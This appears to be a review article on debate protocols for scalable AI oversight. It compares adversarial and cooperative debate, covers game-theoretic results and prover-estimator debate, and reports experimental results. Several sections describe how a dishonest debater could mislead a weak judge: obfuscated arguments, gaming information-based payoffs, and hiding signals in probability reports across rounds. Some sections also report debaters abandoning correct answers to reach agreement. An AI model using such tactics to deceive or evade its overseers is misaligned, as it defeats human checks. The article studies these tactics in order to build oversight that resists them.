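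Debaters can swap answers because both revise at the same time, each responding to the other's previous message. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 swapped answers on a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 24 using 3, 3, 7 and 7 once each. They had to choose which of several options appears as an intermediate result. The right answer is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. Claude gave this answer, while GPT-4o chose 6.

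On the first turn, GPT-4o and Claude each adopted the other's answer. On the second, each returned to its original answer. On the third, GPT-4o switched to 3/7 again and Claude kept that answer, which ended the exchange. GPT-4o reported high confidence on all three turns, though it changed its answer each time.

The main question was whether a solution had to use all four numbers. GPT-4o had relied on 3 × 7 + 3, which equals 24 but leaves out a 7. Claude pointed out this conflict only on the third turn. Before that, it had compared the approaches by how clear and natural they were, so it gave up a correct solution for one that broke the rules. The exchange still ended well, but with slightly different timing it could have stopped at 6. If Claude had adopted GPT-4o's answer on the first turn while GPT-4o kept it, they would have agreed on the wrong answer immediately.

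### Mediation and double crux

The researchers modelled disagreement resolution on human mediation, in which a mediator helps the parties settle a dispute themselves rather than ruling on it. Mediators identify the main point of contention, encourage each side to acknowledge what the other has right, and gradually narrow the disagreement. In the protocol, the debaters must apply these strategies to their own dispute without a mediator. The judge could have mediated, but appears only after the debaters have finished.

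A more specific source is double crux, a technique that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught at its workshops on reasoning. Suppose one person believes middle-school pupils should wear uniforms and another disagrees. They look for a second statement that they also disagree about, and that would change either person's mind about uniforms if that person turned out to be wrong about it. For instance, the supporter may believe uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. If this is a double crux, the supporter would stop supporting uniforms on learning that it was false, and the opponent would accept them on learning that it was true.

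At that point, the two people agree on what would settle the question, though they haven't settled it yet. Ideally, the second statement is also more concrete and easier to check than the first. If it isn't, they repeat the search one level down. In CFAR's instructions, participants first define their terms and choose a specific case, since some disagreements disappear once the wording is clear. They then look for their cruxes, imagine each possible outcome to test whether it would change their minds, and repeat the process if necessary.

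The price example has a crux of this kind, because either debater should change its answer if it learns it was wrong about the second percentage.

Disagreement resolution has a weaker requirement for a crux, which can be any disputed point in the two arguments, even if settling it wouldn't change either debater's answer. In the number puzzle, Claude and GPT-4o could have argued indefinitely about which approach was more natural without learning which one followed the rules. CFAR also advises people to look for their own cruxes before hearing their partner's, so that one person's view doesn't set the terms of the discussion. In disagreement resolution, the models write their first answers independently but look for conflicts only after reading each other's reasoning.

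Double crux offers useful ideas, but the sources contain little evidence that it works. CFAR admitted that it hadn't fully worked out how people find cruxes and based its case on experience at workshops. Sabien calls the technique preliminary and tentative in *Double Crux*, a handbook version of it. The case for disagreement resolution has to rest on experiments with models.

### How cooperation goes wrong

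One common failure is echoing, in which debaters repeat each other's arguments instead of checking them. Chen and colleagues found that near-verbatim repetition was the characteristic fault of consensus-seeking debates. Even successful debates can end this way. In the last round of the gem problem, both debaters agreed with the earlier answer of 595 without recalculating it, so their messages would have looked much the same if the answer had been wrong.

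Agreement is weaker evidence after a debate than before it. If A and B independently calculate that the price is 4% lower, each result is some check on the other, but if B calculates it and A only reports being convinced, only one calculation has been made. Du and colleagues found that debaters sometimes converged on a wrong answer and then confidently affirmed that it was correct and consistent with the other debaters' answers.

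Debate can also fail when the debater with the right answer gives way. Chen and colleagues saw this in consensus-seeking debates where one model was much better at the task than the other. In pairs drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model sometimes abandoned a correct judgment to reach agreement, and the pair did about as well as the average of its two members. Across a wider set of pairs, the answer the debaters settled on had little to do with which answer was right.

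In the disagreement resolution experiments, models differed in how much their concessions depended on whether they were right. The rates below are calculated from the paper's figures, which give each type of move as a share of all the model's moves. GPT-4o gave up the right answer on 86% of the turns it began with it and a wrong answer on 87% of the others, so whether it was right made almost no difference. Kimi K2 Thinking was more selective, giving up right answers 27% of the time and wrong ones 48% of the time. A protocol that allows concessions benefits only when models give up wrong answers more readily than right ones, as Kimi did. If a model just becomes more willing to concede, it corrects more wrong answers (recovery) but also abandons more right ones (overthinking) at a similar rate.

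Being outnumbered can add to the pressure on a debater to change its answer. Suppose a third debater joins A and B and makes the same mistake as A. B now reads two answers that contradict its own, although the second gives no new reason to doubt its calculation. If B defers to the majority, the debate loses its only correct answer.

An error that both models make from the start is harder to correct because there may be no disagreement to examine. If A and B both answer that the price is back where it began, ColMAD accepts the answer without a debate. Chen and colleagues calculated how many errors two models could avoid if someone picked the right answer whenever they differed. Depending on the pair and the task, this would remove between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors. Both models make the remaining 23% to 82%. Error-detection questions have only two possible answers, so two wrong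 models must agree, and ColMAD never examines those errors. Skipping the debate does save computation and prevent two correct models from talking each other out of their answer.

Disagreement resolution has the same blind spot, which its experiments don't measure. The researchers tested only questions on which exactly one of the two debaters was initially right. This is a sensible way to study how disagreements end, but it leaves out every question on which both were wrong. Consensus-seeking debate at least lets debaters reconsider answers they agree on, though this may not help much. Du and colleagues found it very difficult to change a debater's mind when all the copies had given the same answer.

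The protocols also differ in what a judge can do about these failures. In collaborative debate, the judge reads both sides of any disagreement, even if one debater has conceded several points. In disagreement resolution, a mistaken concession can end the exchange, and the judge then sees both debaters recommend the same wrong answer. The judge may reject that answer, but GPT-4o-mini almost never overruled an agreement in these experiments. Du and colleagues' consensus-seeking procedure has no judge.

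### What if a debater is dishonest?

All of these failures can occur even when every debater is trying to help. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* assumes that debaters generally follow their instructions and reason reliably. The researchers state that a fundamentally dishonest model would leave disagreement resolution and adversarial debate "similarly vulnerable", and they limit their comparison to competent models that cooperate. ColMAD depends on a similar assumption. Its self-audit is meant to make debaters more honest, but a debater that wants to deceive can name a harmless weakness and hide the serious one. CFAR also lists good faith among the prerequisites for double crux between people.

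The claim that both protocols are similarly vulnerable is plausible if the debaters collude, but less so if only one is dishonest. Suppose A knows that the price is 4% lower but wants the judge to accept that it is back where it began. In adversarial debate, B must keep opposing A, so the judge at least sees B defend the right answer. In disagreement resolution, A can also succeed by persuading B, after which nobody defends the right answer. But if A fails to persuade B, the judge faces much the same choice under either protocol, and a weak judge may choose wrongly in both. The paper doesn't test any of these cases.

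In the nearest test, researchers told one debater to be more ingratiating by mirroring the other's views, avoiding strong caveats and getting the other debater to adopt its position quickly. They also tried the opposite instruction, to put correctness before agreement. On 126 graduate-level science questions debated by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, between 66.7% and 68.3% of the final answers were right, whichever instruction they used and whichever model received it. This suggests that the protocol can tolerate some flattery. But the ingratiating debater wasn't told to promote a false answer, so the result is weak evidence of how the protocol would handle a model that knows the truth and is trying to conceal it.

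## What each set of incentives rewards

A protocol's rewards determine whether a debater has any reason to tell the truth. Chen and colleagues analyse this with game theory, treating each debater as a player that chooses its messages to maximise a payoff. Their model has a judge and two debaters who disagree about a question with two possible answers. The judge starts with the debaters' first answers and reasoning, *X*₀, and then receives their debate messages, *M*. The judge is an ideal reasoner who weighs everything by the rules of probability, and *R*(*X*₀) is the lowest error rate the judge can reach from *X*₀ alone.

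### Adversarial debate as cheap talk

Suppose the judge is 60% sure that "4% lower" is the right answer in the price example, which gives odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Each message multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the message if the answer is right divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. If B would defend "4% lower" in the same words either way, the ratio is 1 and the judge stays at 60%. A message that is four times as likely when the answer is right raises the odds to 6, or about 86%. The same sentence can therefore be strong or worthless evidence, depending on how likely the debater is to write it when it is false.

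In adversarial debate, each debater's payoff is the probability that the judge picks its side, whether or not that side is right. Chen and colleagues compare this to cheap talk, a game analysed by Crawford and Sobel in 1982, in which a sender's messages don't directly affect its payoff and its interests differ from the receiver's. Cheap-talk games have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages are unrelated to the truth and no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The debaters gain nothing by sending informative messages to a judge who ignores them, and the judge loses nothing by ignoring messages that are uninformative.

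Let *V*(adversarial) be the judge's error rate when the debaters settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the judge. Proposition 2.4 is then

*V*(adversarial) = *R*(*X*₀).

In the worst equilibrium, an ideal judge is wrong exactly as often as it would be without the transcript. It can't do worse, because it can always ignore the transcript, and it may do no better, because one equilibrium is babbling, in which the debaters' messages carry no information. In the example, the judge stays 60% confident and is wrong 40% of the time.

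The proposition means that the wish to win doesn't guarantee any improvement, though it doesn't rule improvement out. Chen et al. accept that the debates in Khan et al. and Kenton et al. informed the judge. The proposition also can't explain why adversarial debate sometimes did worse than a single model in Chen et al.'s own tests, since reading a transcript never harms an ideal judge. They attribute these results to real judges believing invented evidence and overconfident claims.

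### Rewarding agreement or information

In consensus-seeking debate, both debaters receive the same payoff, the probability that their answers match. Chen and colleagues model the outcome as a filter, Φ, which keeps the parts of the transcript that both debaters accept and discards the rest. Proposition 2.6 is

*R*(*X*₀, Φ(*M*)) ≥ *R*(*X*₀, *M*),

so a judge with the filtered transcript makes at least as many errors as one with the full transcript. It makes more if the discarded disagreements would sometimes have changed its decision. Suppose one debater raises an objection that is four times likelier if the answer is wrong. The judge's odds fall from 1.5 to 0.375, or about 27%, and the judge switches sides. If the debater drops the objection for the sake of agreement, the judge stays at 60% and keeps the answer that is probably wrong.

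In collaborative debate, a debater's payoff is the mutual information between its message and the right answer, *Y*, given everything the judge has already read. This quantity, written *I*(*Y*; *m* | *X*₀, earlier messages), measures how much the message reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Proposition 2.8 is

*V*(collaborative) ≤ *R*(*X*₀) = *V*(adversarial),

with a strict inequality if the messages carry any information about *Y* beyond *X*₀.

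That last condition is too weak. Suppose a message sometimes raises the judge's confidence in an answer from 60% to 70% and otherwise lowers it to 55%. The message is informative, but the judge picks the same answer in both cases and is still wrong 40% of the time. Information reduces errors only if it sometimes changes the decision, which is the condition Chen and colleagues use for consensus.

### Testing the claimed ordering

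Chen and colleagues combine the three propositions into an ordering of error rates:

*V*(collaborative) ≤ *V*(consensus) ≤ *R*(*X*₀) = *V*(adversarial).

Adversarial debate is scored by the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, while the two cooperative protocols are scored by the one that is best. If all three are scored by their worst equilibrium, they tie at *R*(*X*₀). Consensus-seeking debaters can get the full payoff by giving the same fixed answer to every question. Collaborative debaters can get theirs by calling every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right, because mutual information measures how closely messages track the answer, regardless of what the words mean. These debaters score as well as honest ones, so a judge who doesn't know which kind it faces can't rely on either.

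Even when all three are scored by their best equilibrium, adversarial debate does worse than the others if both debaters know the answer and can say anything. The judge, the available messages and the payoffs are the same whichever answer is right, so each side wins equally often. Evidence that only one side can produce, such as a verified quotation, breaks this symmetry. So does B's multiplication if the judge can check it, because A has no equally good calculation to offer. Irving and colleagues made the same point in 2018 when they noted that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

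The cheap-talk model leaves out evidence of this kind. It also leaves out judges who learn by following a calculation, because it assumes an ideal reasoner who would have done the calculation already. It therefore fits debates in which the judge can check very little, but fits poorly when the purpose of the debate is to help the judge check claims.

Proposition 2.6 compares a transcript with a filtered copy of itself. This isn't a comparison of two protocols, because debaters who want to agree would write different messages from debaters who want to inform.

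Prompting a model to collaborate or to win does not give it the payoff that the theory assumes. Chen and colleagues suggest training models on information gain as future work. Such training would require the right answers, or good estimates of them, to calculate how informative each message was, whereas the adversarial payoff requires only a verdict. This difference matters for oversight, where the questions of most interest are those whose answers nobody can check.

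The ordering is a good reason to distrust adversarial debate when the judge can't check anything, but it doesn't prove that collaboration is generally better.

### How often agreement has to be right

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* avoids some of these difficulties by counting how exchanges end. For questions on which exactly one debater starts with the right answer, let *T* be the share of exchanges that end in agreement on the truth, *W* the share that end in an agreement trap, and *U* the share left unresolved. Suppose the judge accepts every agreement and picks the right side of an unresolved exchange with probability *q*. Then

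accuracy = *T* + *qU*.

The paper's full formula also allows for a judge who overrules an agreement or picks an answer that neither debater gave, but both were rare. With 60% of debates ending in agreement on the truth, 36% in agreement traps and 4% unresolved, a judge who decides the unresolved debates at chance has an accuracy of 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 62%.

Adversarial debate leaves every exchange unresolved, so its accuracy is the judge's accuracy, *q*. It does better than cooperative debate only if *q* is greater than the share of agreements that are right, *T* / (*T* + *W*), which here is 0.60 / 0.96 = 62.5%. This assumes that the judge is equally good at settling an adversarial debate and an unresolved cooperative one. That may not be true, because the few disagreements that remain after five turns are probably the hardest.

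Under the formula, the judge also contributes little once debaters nearly always agree. Replacing the judge at chance with a perfect one raises accuracy only from 62% to 64%. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in 365 of 367 exchanges, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted 363 of those agreements. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking agreed in 242 of 252, and the same judge accepted them all. Disagreement resolution thus moves most of the decision from the judge to the debaters. This helps if the judge is poor and the debaters' agreements are usually right, but it makes little use of a good judge.

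The paper's Theorem 3 states that disagreement resolution beats adversarial debate when the judge is weak enough and the debaters are well calibrated. It assumes that the weakest judge performs at chance. But in seven of the paper's twelve test conditions, accuracy after adversarial debate was below 50%, although some of those judges may have picked an answer that neither debater gave. If persuasive debaters can push a judge's accuracy below chance, the case for disagreement resolution is stronger than the theorem implies.

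The calibration half of the theorem is less secure. Let β be the average squared difference between a debater's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. According to the proof, a debater is wrong with probability at most 4β, so both debaters are right with probability at least 1 − 8β. But the paper defines confidence here as the probability the debater gives the *right* answer. A debater that is always certain of a wrong answer gives the right one a probability of 0, and its outcome is also 0, so β is 0 even though the debater is always wrong.

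The bound does hold if confidence means a debater's confidence in its own answer and is at least 0.5. The experiments measured confidence this way, but they counted "high" confidence as only 0.75. Even a debater that was always right and always highly confident would have β = 0.25² = 0.0625, and the theorem would then guarantee agreement on the truth only 50% of the time, which a judge could match by guessing between the two answers. The measured frequency of each ending is therefore a better guide than the theorem.

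### Why honesty could win an adversarial debate

The strongest case for adversarial incentives assumes a judge who can check small claims. Irving and colleagues make this case using computational complexity, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone can answer questions in P, the class of problems it can solve in a reasonable time. With one adviser supplying evidence the judge can check, it can answer questions in NP. Each further round of reply extends the range. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, optimal debaters let the judge answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

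One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to divide her count, and claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second count. She divides it again, claiming one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again disputes the second. After two more divisions, she is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge checks that 15 = 3 × 5 and rules for Bob. The judge only had to add small numbers and check whether one number was prime. A range up to a billion would take only about 30 divisions.

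If Alice had said six, Bob would have had no winning reply. Her best strategy is therefore to tell the truth from the start, although she is rewarded only for winning, as in Chen and colleagues' model. Honesty wins because every lie about a total implies a lie about one of its parts, and the judge can check the smallest part.

Alice's freedom to choose her own answer also matters. When both debaters can choose, Irving and colleagues hope that in equilibrium both will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. This can't happen when sides are assigned. An experiment with assigned sides can still show whether the honest debater tends to win, and so whether honesty would be the better strategy for a debater free to choose.

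### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong. The 2018 theory assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in 2020, in debates between people. The questions were mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics, according to Michael and colleagues. Debaters defending wrong answers could build long, complicated chains of argument, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that their opponents had no short, simple rebuttal. Such chains are called obfuscated arguments.

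*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using a number that is the product of two very large primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, so both know that the claim about at least one range is false. But identifying a false claim means finding a factor, which is so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on the difficulty. The honest debater has to guess which range to dispute, and will probably guess wrong and lose.

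This is a serious objection to the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. Here the lie takes little effort, and a debater of equal ability would find it practically impossible to refute.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offers an earlier solution, in which the honest side can win with a reasonable amount of computation even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, even though the judge needs to check only a few of them. This removes a main attraction of the 2018 proposal, which let debaters go straight to the disputed part and leave the rest unwritten.

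### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps the division into smaller claims but no longer asks the opponent to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it down. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. The procedure is:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw from this probability matches its answer.
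2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A program draws one combination at random from these probabilities, works out what it implies for the current claim, and settles the bet.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim to examine next, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
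6. At the last level, human judgement of the remaining claim settles the bet.

Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 90% probability and the prover bets that this is too high. The prover gains 0.9 if the draw implies that the claim is false and loses 0.1 if it implies that the claim is true. If the estimator's probabilities are consistent from one level to the next, the prover gains nothing on average, because 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. The prover profits on average only if it can tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

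This removes the advantage of obfuscation. In the factoring example, suppose one of ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator answers that the number isn't prime and assigns each range a 10% chance of containing the factor, which is consistent. The prover must choose a range and bet against the 90% probability that the range contains no factor. It can't locate the factor either, so its expected gain is zero, and it has also lost the initial reward for a matching answer.

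Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. Let *s* be the size of the initial reward. An honest prover that can answer all its own subclaims, and whose argument is stable in a sense explained below, can expect a total payoff of at least *s* against any estimator. And for every prover, there is an estimator, using a limited multiple of the prover's computation, that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

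*s* × (the share of questions it answers correctly) + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A prover that often lies therefore earns less than an honest one.

An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims can't have a large effect on its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the support fell to half, so ρ = 4. In a proof with 100 steps that all have to be correct, a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to certain failure, so ρ = 100.

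Some true arguments are unstable, and the protocol rejects them because it can't distinguish them from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this makes the protocol less useful but no less safe, since the estimator can still defeat false arguments. They suggest using computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest. An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. The July 2026 revision corrects this by limiting the overall probability of error in each subclaim.

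The guarantee requires a lot of computation. The initial reward is *s* = 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, *s* is 1/256, and η must be even smaller. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with 1/η² and with *q*2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per step. The factor *q*2^(3*q*) is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for the ten in the factoring example.

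The proof also constructs the estimator from the right answers, which in general would take an exponential amount of computation to find. It shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to find one, so training would have to find it. The result concerns average payoffs over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong on any particular one.

Even with these limits, prover-estimator debate answers the cheap-talk objection better than the 2018 theory does, because it doesn't assume that an honest debater can find every flaw. It also changes what the adversarial side rewards, since the estimator can win by being honestly uncertain, whereas an ordinary debater gains nothing by admitting that it can't find the mistake.

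### What a correct verdict leaves open

A debater can usually win with true statements in several ways, all for the same payoff. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater that uses this freedom to pursue another goal. For instance, it could correctly argue that a drug is safe while choosing the studies that make one manufacturer look good.

In the 2023 protocol, a debater reports the probability of each step in a long computation, and the judge tolerates small errors. For computations that are not very sensitive to such errors, the tolerance can be about 1/600. A debater can shift every report slightly up or down within this tolerance to signal something unrelated to the question. One shift reveals almost nothing, but the information grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking the reports over a series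 of rounds for errors in a consistent direction. This gives the judge extra work and limits this strategy, but the transcript could still carry other hidden information.

Collaborative payoffs reward information about the question. They too leave a debater free to influence the judge's view of anything else without penalty.

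## Direct comparisons of the two kinds of protocol

Two studies have compared adversarial and cooperative protocols on the same questions with the same models. The cooperative protocols did better in both, often by a wide margin, but the margin depends heavily on how the researchers scored the answers and chose the questions. Simpler methods sometimes did as well as either kind of debate.

### Finding errors in model answers

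Chen and colleagues tested how well debaters find errors in another model's work. They used ReaLMistake, a collection of model responses in which people have marked the errors. The main experiment used 140 GPT-4 responses for each of three tasks: writing a maths problem to a specification, checking claims against supplied evidence, and deciding whether a question is answerable. About 62% of the responses contain an error.

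The main score, F2, combines two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged responses that really contain an error. Recall, *R*, is the share of faulty responses that the system flags. Then

F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*),

which Chen and colleagues multiply by 100. They chose it because it gives more weight to recall, and an error detector should miss as few errors as possible. A system with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 64, while one with 60% precision and 90% recall scores 82.

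The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds for four pairings of models. The table gives the average F2. The first model in each pairing was also the judge.

| Debaters | Better model alone | Adversarial debate | Consensus-seeking debate | Collaborative debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
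| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaborative debate beat adversarial debate by 12 to 37 points and consensus-seeking debate by 0.6 to 2.6, and both leads are statistically significant for every model pairing. Because the lead over consensus-seeking debate is small, most of the gain over adversarial debate comes from something the two cooperative protocols share. Collaborative debate scored 2.1 to 2.6 points higher than the better model working alone in three pairings and 1.5 points lower in the fourth.

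### How much of the lead comes from flagging more

Systems that flag almost everything have an advantage under F2. Most of the responses are faulty, so a rule that flagged every one would average 89, which is about what people scored on the same tasks and more than any debate protocol scored. On a second set of responses, written by Llama 2, the same rule would score about 95, while the best collaborative result was 94.

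Chen and colleagues also give F1 scores, which weigh precision and recall equally. F1 and F2 together are enough to work out how many responses each protocol flagged. In one run of the maths task with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, 87 of the 140 responses were faulty. Collaborative debate flagged 135 responses, including all 87 faulty ones and 48 of the 53 correct ones. Adversarial debate flagged 84 responses, 56 faulty and 28 correct.

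A protocol that distinguishes good responses from bad should flag a much larger share of the faulty ones than of the correct ones. Flagging every response would give a difference of zero. In this run, collaborative debate flagged 100% of the faulty responses and 91% of the correct ones, a difference of 9 points. Adversarial debate flagged 64% of the faulty responses and 53% of the correct ones, a difference of 12 points.

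The same calculation is possible for two of the three tasks in all six pairings of the single-run experiment, which gives 12 comparisons. Collaborative and adversarial debate each separate faulty from correct responses better in six of them. These comparisons are noisy, because each involves only 53 correct responses, but they suggest that much of the large F2 gap reflects how readily each protocol flags responses as faulty. Someone who wants to catch every faulty response may prefer the protocol that flags more, but a single model told to flag anything doubtful might work as well.

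The content of the debates gives better support for collaboration. Chen and colleagues had an independent rater check the claims debaters made about responses on which the two models' first answers differed. Collaborative debates had the largest share of claims that the rater found supported. They also had the most claims per response that were both supported and enough on their own to settle the verdict. Adversarial debates had the largest share of contradicted claims.

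In a further check on the maths task, with Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1, the researchers looked for mentions of the specific errors that human annotators had identified. Collaborative debates mentioned them more often than adversarial ones in four of five categories and equally often in the fifth. However, some categories seem to contain only a handful of cases, and collaborative debate beat DeepSeek-R1 alone in only two of the five.

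### Equal budgets and agreed answers

Chen and colleagues tested whether extra computation explains the gains by comparing collaborative debate with self-consistency using about the same number of tokens (roughly 14,700, or 14 samples from one model). Collaborative debate scored higher than self-consistency with either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. Self-consistency scores for both models soon stopped improving with more samples.

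The researchers also sampled both models repeatedly and took a vote, which is a more demanding baseline because it draws on both models. Voting levelled off at an F2 of about 82 by 28 model calls, below collaborative debate. But the lead is only about 1.5 points if the ten-seed average of 83.5 is the right figure to compare, and debate may again score higher on F2 because it flags more. The result is modest evidence that the exchange adds something beyond the use of two different models.

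The gap between the protocols may also arise because only collaborative debate skips questions on which both models agree. In adversarial debate, a debater may have to attack a correct answer that both models gave. When Chen and colleagues let adversarial debate skip these questions too, its scores rose, so some of its deficit came from unnecessary arguments. It still scored below collaborative debate with every pairing, even when collaborative debate no longer skipped them.

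Consensus-seeking debate may be more token-efficient than collaborative or adversarial debate. In a comparison with Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini, it used about 7,700 tokens per question, against 13,300 for collaborative debate and 11,400 for adversarial debate. However, it scored lower in that comparison than in the main results, so the implementation may have differed.

### Mathematics and harmful requests

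Chen and colleagues ran smaller tests with two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and fixed the number of model calls. On AIME-2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, collaborative debate with 16 calls solved six problems (20%), and Qwen2.5-7B alone solved four (13.3%). A difference of two problems is weak evidence. With four calls, adversarial debate did best, solving five problems, while collaborative debate solved three.

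On GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems, collaborative debate solved 90.0% to 90.6% and never beat Qwen2.5-7B working alone. Adversarial debate solved 88.4% with four calls but only 47.4% with eight.

Collaborative debate had its clearest advantage in a test of how often harmful requests got a harmful response. At most 0.3% did with collaborative debate, compared with 7% to 30% with adversarial debate, 20% to 23% with consensus-seeking debate and 15% to 32% for Qwen2.5-7B alone. This score counts only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether collaborative debate would also refuse harmless ones.

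### Expert questions on which two models disagree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests debaters that are much better at the task than the judge. GPT-4o debated Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 debated Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three collections of difficult multiple-choice questions.

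The researchers kept only the 620 questions on which exactly one debater was initially right (367 for GPT-4o and Claude, 253 for GLM-4.6 and Kimi). In adversarial debate, each debater had to defend its first answer for five rounds. The table shows the percentage of right answers, averaged over the judges and question collections.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
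|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Always trusting the stronger debater | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

The two pairs, three collections and two judges make 12 conditions. Disagreement resolution beat adversarial debate in ten of them, and eight of those leads were statistically significant. Adversarial debate led in the other two, by 3.6 and 6.8 points, but neither lead was significant.

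### What the baselines imply

The judge's unaided accuracy, 19.6%, is a misleading baseline because an unaided judge has to choose among all the options. With the debaters' help, the judge chooses between two answers, one of which is right, so guessing would give 50%. Narrowing the choice to two answers therefore accounts for about 30 of the 42 points that disagreement resolution adds. Adversarial debate, at 49.2%, did no better than guessing between the two answers.

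Double consultancy controls for this because it also presents both answers. It beat adversarial debate in eight of the 12 conditions, and by almost eight points on average. Here the adversarial exchange apparently did more harm than good. In the self-play experiments with hidden stories, by contrast, debate did as well as double consultancy or slightly better. One difference is that those debaters could catch each other misusing a text that the judge couldn't read.

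Disagreement resolution beat double consultancy by five points on average, entirely because of GLM-4.6 and Kimi. With GPT-4o and Claude, it did worse overall because of Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored about 38% and double consultancy scored about 57%. The paper suggests that following several turns may have overloaded the judge, GPT-4o-mini. But the judge accepted almost every agreement between the debaters, so a likelier cause is that they often agreed on the wrong answer. Claude was right on 64% of these questions at the start, and many of those correct answers were lost during the exchange.

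Always trusting the stronger debater is the hardest baseline in the table to beat. It requires no discussion, but the overseer must know which model tends to be right when the two disagree. Disagreement resolution beat it in five of the 12 conditions, four of them on GPQA. An overseer wouldn't always know which model to trust on a new kind of question, but might well know from experience that one is generally better.

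The researchers addressed this imbalance in a second test by dropping questions until each debater was right about half the time, so that always trusting the same model would give about 50% accuracy. Disagreement resolution averaged 58.8% across the 12 conditions, compared with 42.4% for adversarial debate, and scored higher in 11 of them. This is stronger evidence than the main result for the claim that an exchange can identify the right answer, because deferring to the better model no longer helps. But the test didn't include double consultancy, so it doesn't show whether the judge would have done as well by reading two independent cases.

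### The effect of selecting disagreements

Keeping only questions on which the models disagree makes the protocols easier to compare, but it enlarges the differences between them. When the models agree, a protocol that accepts their agreement leaves their answer unchanged. Suppose a quarter of all questions meet the paper's selection rule, and the protocols perform equally on the rest. The 12.9-point lead of disagreement resolution over adversarial debate would then shrink to 12.9 × 0.25, or about 3.2 points, on the whole set. Chen and colleagues score every response, so their results are closer to what a user would see. Their debaters' first answers differed on 25% to 40% of the responses.

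The selection may also make adversarial debate harder to judge. Both debaters chose their own answers, so the one with the wrong answer presumably believed it. The judge would then lose any help it normally gets from a debater's reluctance to defend a falsehood. This setup is arguably more realistic for honest mistakes, but it provides less evidence about whether debate can catch a model that lies.

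### A broader benchmark, and debate against repeated sampling

A third comparison, *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers more tasks. It tested several protocols on 13 collections of questions, usually with 500 questions from each. The consensus-seeking debate followed Du and colleagues' procedure, with three copies of a model and two rounds, and the adversarial debate followed Liang and colleagues' protocol. Self-consistency used five answers. The table shows average accuracy on the seven text-only collections, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and science.

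| Model | One answer | Self-consistency | Adversarial debate | Consensus-seeking debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 38.2 | 53.9 |
| InternLM3 8B | 60.3 | 61.5 | 57.1 | 61.3 |
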